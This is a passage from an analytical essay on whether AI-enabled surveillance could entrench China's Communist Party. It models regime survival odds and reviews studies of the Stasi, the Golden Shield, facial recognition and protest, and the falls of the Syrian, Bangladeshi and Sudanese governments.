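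Gorbachev lost control of his reforms, whereas Mexico's PRI gave up power in stages. It let an independent body run elections from 1996, lost its majority in the lower house in 1997, and conceded the presidency on election night in 2000. Xi may make other mistakes, but he is unlikely to repeat Gorbachev's, because he has studied the Soviet collapse closely. Soon after taking office, he told officials that nobody in Moscow had been man enough to resist.

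Mexico's PRI solved succession without advanced technology. Each president served a single six-year term, chose the next candidate and left office. China seemed to be developing a looser version of this when Jiang Zemin handed the Party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002 and Hu handed it to Xi in 2012. Xi ended the pattern by taking a third term in 2022.

That may have put the Party in a riskier category. Geddes and colleagues distinguish regimes in which a party can sometimes constrain its leader from those in which it cannot, and Shih's account of today's Standing Committee fits the second type better. The median military or personal regime lasted only eight years, but most of those regimes had no organisation comparable to the Party, which has roughly 100 million members and controls the army. Regimes also nearly always survive the year after a dictator dies in office. Xi's death would endanger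 the Party mainly if his colleagues could not agree on a successor.

Specialists have often predicted the Party's fall and been wrong. In 2001 the lawyer Gordon Chang gave it about ten years. In 2015 David Shambaugh, a leading scholar of the Party, wrote that its endgame had begun. By contrast, few experts on the Soviet Union expected its collapse, even in 1988.

A cruder method uses only the length of the Party's rule. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed in 1993 that if we observe something at a random point in its life, its chance of lasting another *t* years is its present age divided by that age plus *t*. The Party has ruled for 77 years, so this gives it a 77/97, or 79 percent, chance of ruling for another 20 years and a 77/127, or 61 percent, chance of ruling for another 50. A constant 1 percent yearly risk of losing power gives similar results. I would not trust the second digit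 of either percentage, but they are a reasonable place to start before considering AI.

### How large a cut lock-in would need

If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Small differences in the yearly risk add up over time.

| Yearly chance of falling | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
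| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | Practically never |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% | Practically never |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.2% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Halving the regime's yearly risk of falling, from 2 to 1 percent, would matter a great deal to people living in China today, because it would raise the regime's chance of lasting another 50 years from 36 to 61 percent. But a 1 percent yearly risk is still nowhere near lock-in. A 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500, roughly 190 times lower than 2 percent. The same chance of lasting a million years would require a risk roughly 190,000 times lower than 2 percent.

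Eliminating one cause of regime collapse cannot reduce the risk that much. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, and uprisings account for a fifth of that risk. If AI made uprisings impossible and changed nothing else, the annual risk would fall to 1.6 percent, and the chance of lasting 50 years would rise from 36 to 45 percent. Coups, wars and failed successions would still bring down nearly every such regime within a few centuries.

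The constant rate is a simplification. Dangers tend to arrive together, so a regime may be quite safe for decades and then face most of its lifetime risk in a single year. Geddes and colleagues counted 16 countries that were communist in 1988. Within a few years, five had ceased to exist, one had collapsed into fighting between warlords, five had become democracies, and only five, including China, still had communist governments.

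Nobody knows how much AI will change the rate at which regimes fall, and this uncertainty matters most for the distant future. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI leaves the Party's yearly risk of losing power at 2 percent and a 10 percent chance that it cuts the risk to 0.01 percent. The Party would then have a 43 percent chance of lasting 50 years, mostly from the case where AI leaves the risk unchanged. It would have a 9 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the case where AI cuts the risk. Past regimes are therefore a fair guide to the next few decades but offer little help in judging whether lock-in is possible.

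### What informers did to East Germany

The longest follow-up of mass surveillance concerns the Stasi, whose number of informers per head varied widely from place to place. Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people already distrusted the state.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of an administrative border. People on the two sides were similar, but different Stasi offices ran the informers, and some recruited more than others. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and higher unemployment, and fewer of them were self-employed.

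An earlier version of the research, IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, estimated that turnout in later elections would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying. More heavily watched counties also produced fewer patents per person, perhaps because starting a business or working on an invention requires trusting strangers.

These are harms to society, and it is unclear whether they helped or hurt the regime while it lasted. Distrust makes neighbours less likely to plan a revolt together, but it also makes the country poorer. AI surveillance might do less of this damage. East Germans learned that a colleague or a spouse might be reporting on them, and cameras don't give people that reason to distrust each other.

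People may also grow used to being watched. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that digital surveillance in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they learn how rarely violations are punished. To keep the effect strong, a government would have to punish people often enough to remind everyone else, which could anger the public.

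### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Dictators who cannot tell their serious opponents from people who only grumble have to buy off both. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance lets the police identify and arrest the few people likely to organise a protest, so the government can spend less on keeping everybody else content.

Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield, a police system that the central government paid for and introduced in stages. The first stage linked population records to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the police in that person's home area, who could stop the journey. Later stages added street cameras.

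Some places received each stage years before others, so Xu could compare how about 3,000 counties changed before and after it arrived. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties where the first stage was complete by 2005 than elsewhere. The higher estimate rests on the assumption that spending would otherwise have moved in parallel across counties, while the lower one is from a method that accounts for the possibility that counties already spending more on repression got the system sooner.

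The cameras came to 660 trial counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners there using a database that a US government commission compiles from the lists of human rights groups. The cameras added about 0.1 new political prisoners a year to a county's average of 0.13, nearly doubling it. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the difference between trial counties and others had disappeared. Perhaps the police had already arrested most of the activists they could find, or the remaining activists had learned to hide.

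In counties with the first stage, welfare spending grew by roughly 31 million yuan less per county, and security spending grew by about 29 million more. Counties with cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had. Xu also found smaller harvests there and took this as a sign that officials had neglected farming. I find that less convincing, since counties chosen for cameras may have been turning fields into suburbs.

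Xu's results suggest that better information about citizens does not make a dictatorship treat them better, even though a government could have used the same system to find out who needed a clinic. But the study covers how officials behaved and does not measure whether the Party became more secure in power.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Surveillance can look useless because police buy it where they expect trouble, or more effective than it is because rich and stable governments can afford more of it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to separate the effect of surveillance from these factors.

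Researchers combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchase records. After unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level above a county, the police there bought more facial-recognition AI over the next three months, even when chance weather had partly caused the unrest. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and assigned a larger share of new hires to desk jobs.

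Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by looking at weather that usually brings more unrest, especially on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. Police cannot control the weather, so it serves as something like an experiment. If facial recognition helps police, such weather should add less unrest in places that have already bought a lot of the technology.

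Where police had already bought one standard deviation more AI, a large but not extreme difference between prefectures, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no difference either, so it is less likely that the results only reflect modern or well-run places having less unrest.

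The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise, and two of its four versions are statistically significant only at a loose threshold. Although the weather is random, police did not buy AI at random, so those who bought it may also have done something else that worked. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

They also found that government spending on repression led to more innovation. In the two years after a company won its first police contract following local unrest, it produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, agree that police data can help AI companies, but they think censorship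 and political control harm most other research.

A newer study, the August 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the main finding with much finer detail. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests in China. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, and some protesters seem to have moved a block or two away. The city-wide result is only a correlation, but two studies with different data now suggest that facial recognition matters more than cameras, probably because it lets police find organisers before a crowd forms.

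### Whether regimes that watch more last longer

A regime that faces fewer protests does not necessarily last longer. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared autocracies across many countries, using experts' ratings of how much each government censored, monitored and shut down online activity. Autocracies that did more of this faced a lower risk of protest. They also used more torture and imprisonment, so digital tools had not replaced older methods. These regimes lasted slightly longer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

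The comparison also doesn't separate cause from effect, a problem that Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid. The monarchies of the Persian Gulf can buy the best surveillance in the world because they have oil money and have been in power for generations, so their surveillance may be more a result of their long rule than a cause of it.

*The Digital Dictators*, an essay by the same three researchers that Democracy Digest quotes, repeats the finding that digital repression goes with fewer protests. It also makes the bolder claim that autocracies have lasted longer as digital tools spread, with the typical one ruling for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then.

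Much of that change could have come from a shift in the mix of regimes. Military juntas fall more often than any other kind of regime, and they became much rarer after the 1980s. If half of all autocracies were juntas with a 13 percent yearly risk of falling, and half were party regimes with a 3 percent risk, the average risk would be 8 percent. If juntas then shrank to a tenth of the total, the average would drop to 4 percent, even though no regime had become safer.

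The Chinese results allow a rough estimate of the effect. The regime in the earlier example has a 2 percent yearly risk of falling, a fifth of it from uprisings, and a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If facial recognition prevented a quarter of the uprisings, the yearly risk would fall to 1.9 percent and the chance of lasting 50 years would rise to 38 percent. If uprisings made up half the risk, as they might today, and AI with cameras prevented half of them, the risk would fall to 1.5 percent and the chance would rise to 47 percent. These figures assume that whatever stops a small protest over wages also stops a revolution, which nobody has tested.

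These studies also did not measure whether surveillance prevents coups by insiders, which is much harder to study because governments rarely publish lists of the plots they have stopped.

Most of the evidence is also older than capable language models. The prisoner records that Xu used end in 2017, and the unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020. The software in these studies matched faces and searched for keywords. It could not read a private conversation and judge what the speakers meant, or run an investigation by itself as an AI agent might. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2025) extends the international ratings to 2024 and separates what governments do from what they are able to do. That should help researchers repeat the test, though the data end only two years after ChatGPT appeared.

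In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance and policing in democracies and autocracies, including licence-plate readers in the United States and the platform that selects people for investigation in Xinjiang. They found some of the same weaknesses in both kinds of country, such as officials who ignored rules requiring a person to check the software's decisions. An elected leader who wanted to weaken the courts and the press could build on surveillance systems already in place.

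### Regimes that fell while watching

East Germany is the best-known regime to have fallen despite intense surveillance, but Syria and Bangladesh are more recent cases. The Assad family ruled Syria for over 50 years with several rival intelligence agencies, which spied on the public and on one another. Rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024, and Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December. Many of his soldiers had abandoned their positions, and Russia and Iran did not send enough help to save him. Bangladesh's prime minister fled in August 2024, even though the country had a national centre for intercepting calls and messages.

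In both countries the government fell once its soldiers would no longer fight for it, and by then the authorities hardly needed software to identify their opponents. These cases do not prove that surveillance fails, because revolts that police prevent rarely make the news, and neither government had anything like China's facial-recognition network.

Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, was overthrown in April 2019 by his security chiefs, including Salah Gosh, the head of his intelligence service. The service had bought phone spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. Hours before the coup, Gosh assured Bashir that the protesters camped outside army headquarters were no threat, according to a later Reuters investigation. Better surveillance of the protesters would not have saved Bashir, because the man in charge of it had changed sides.
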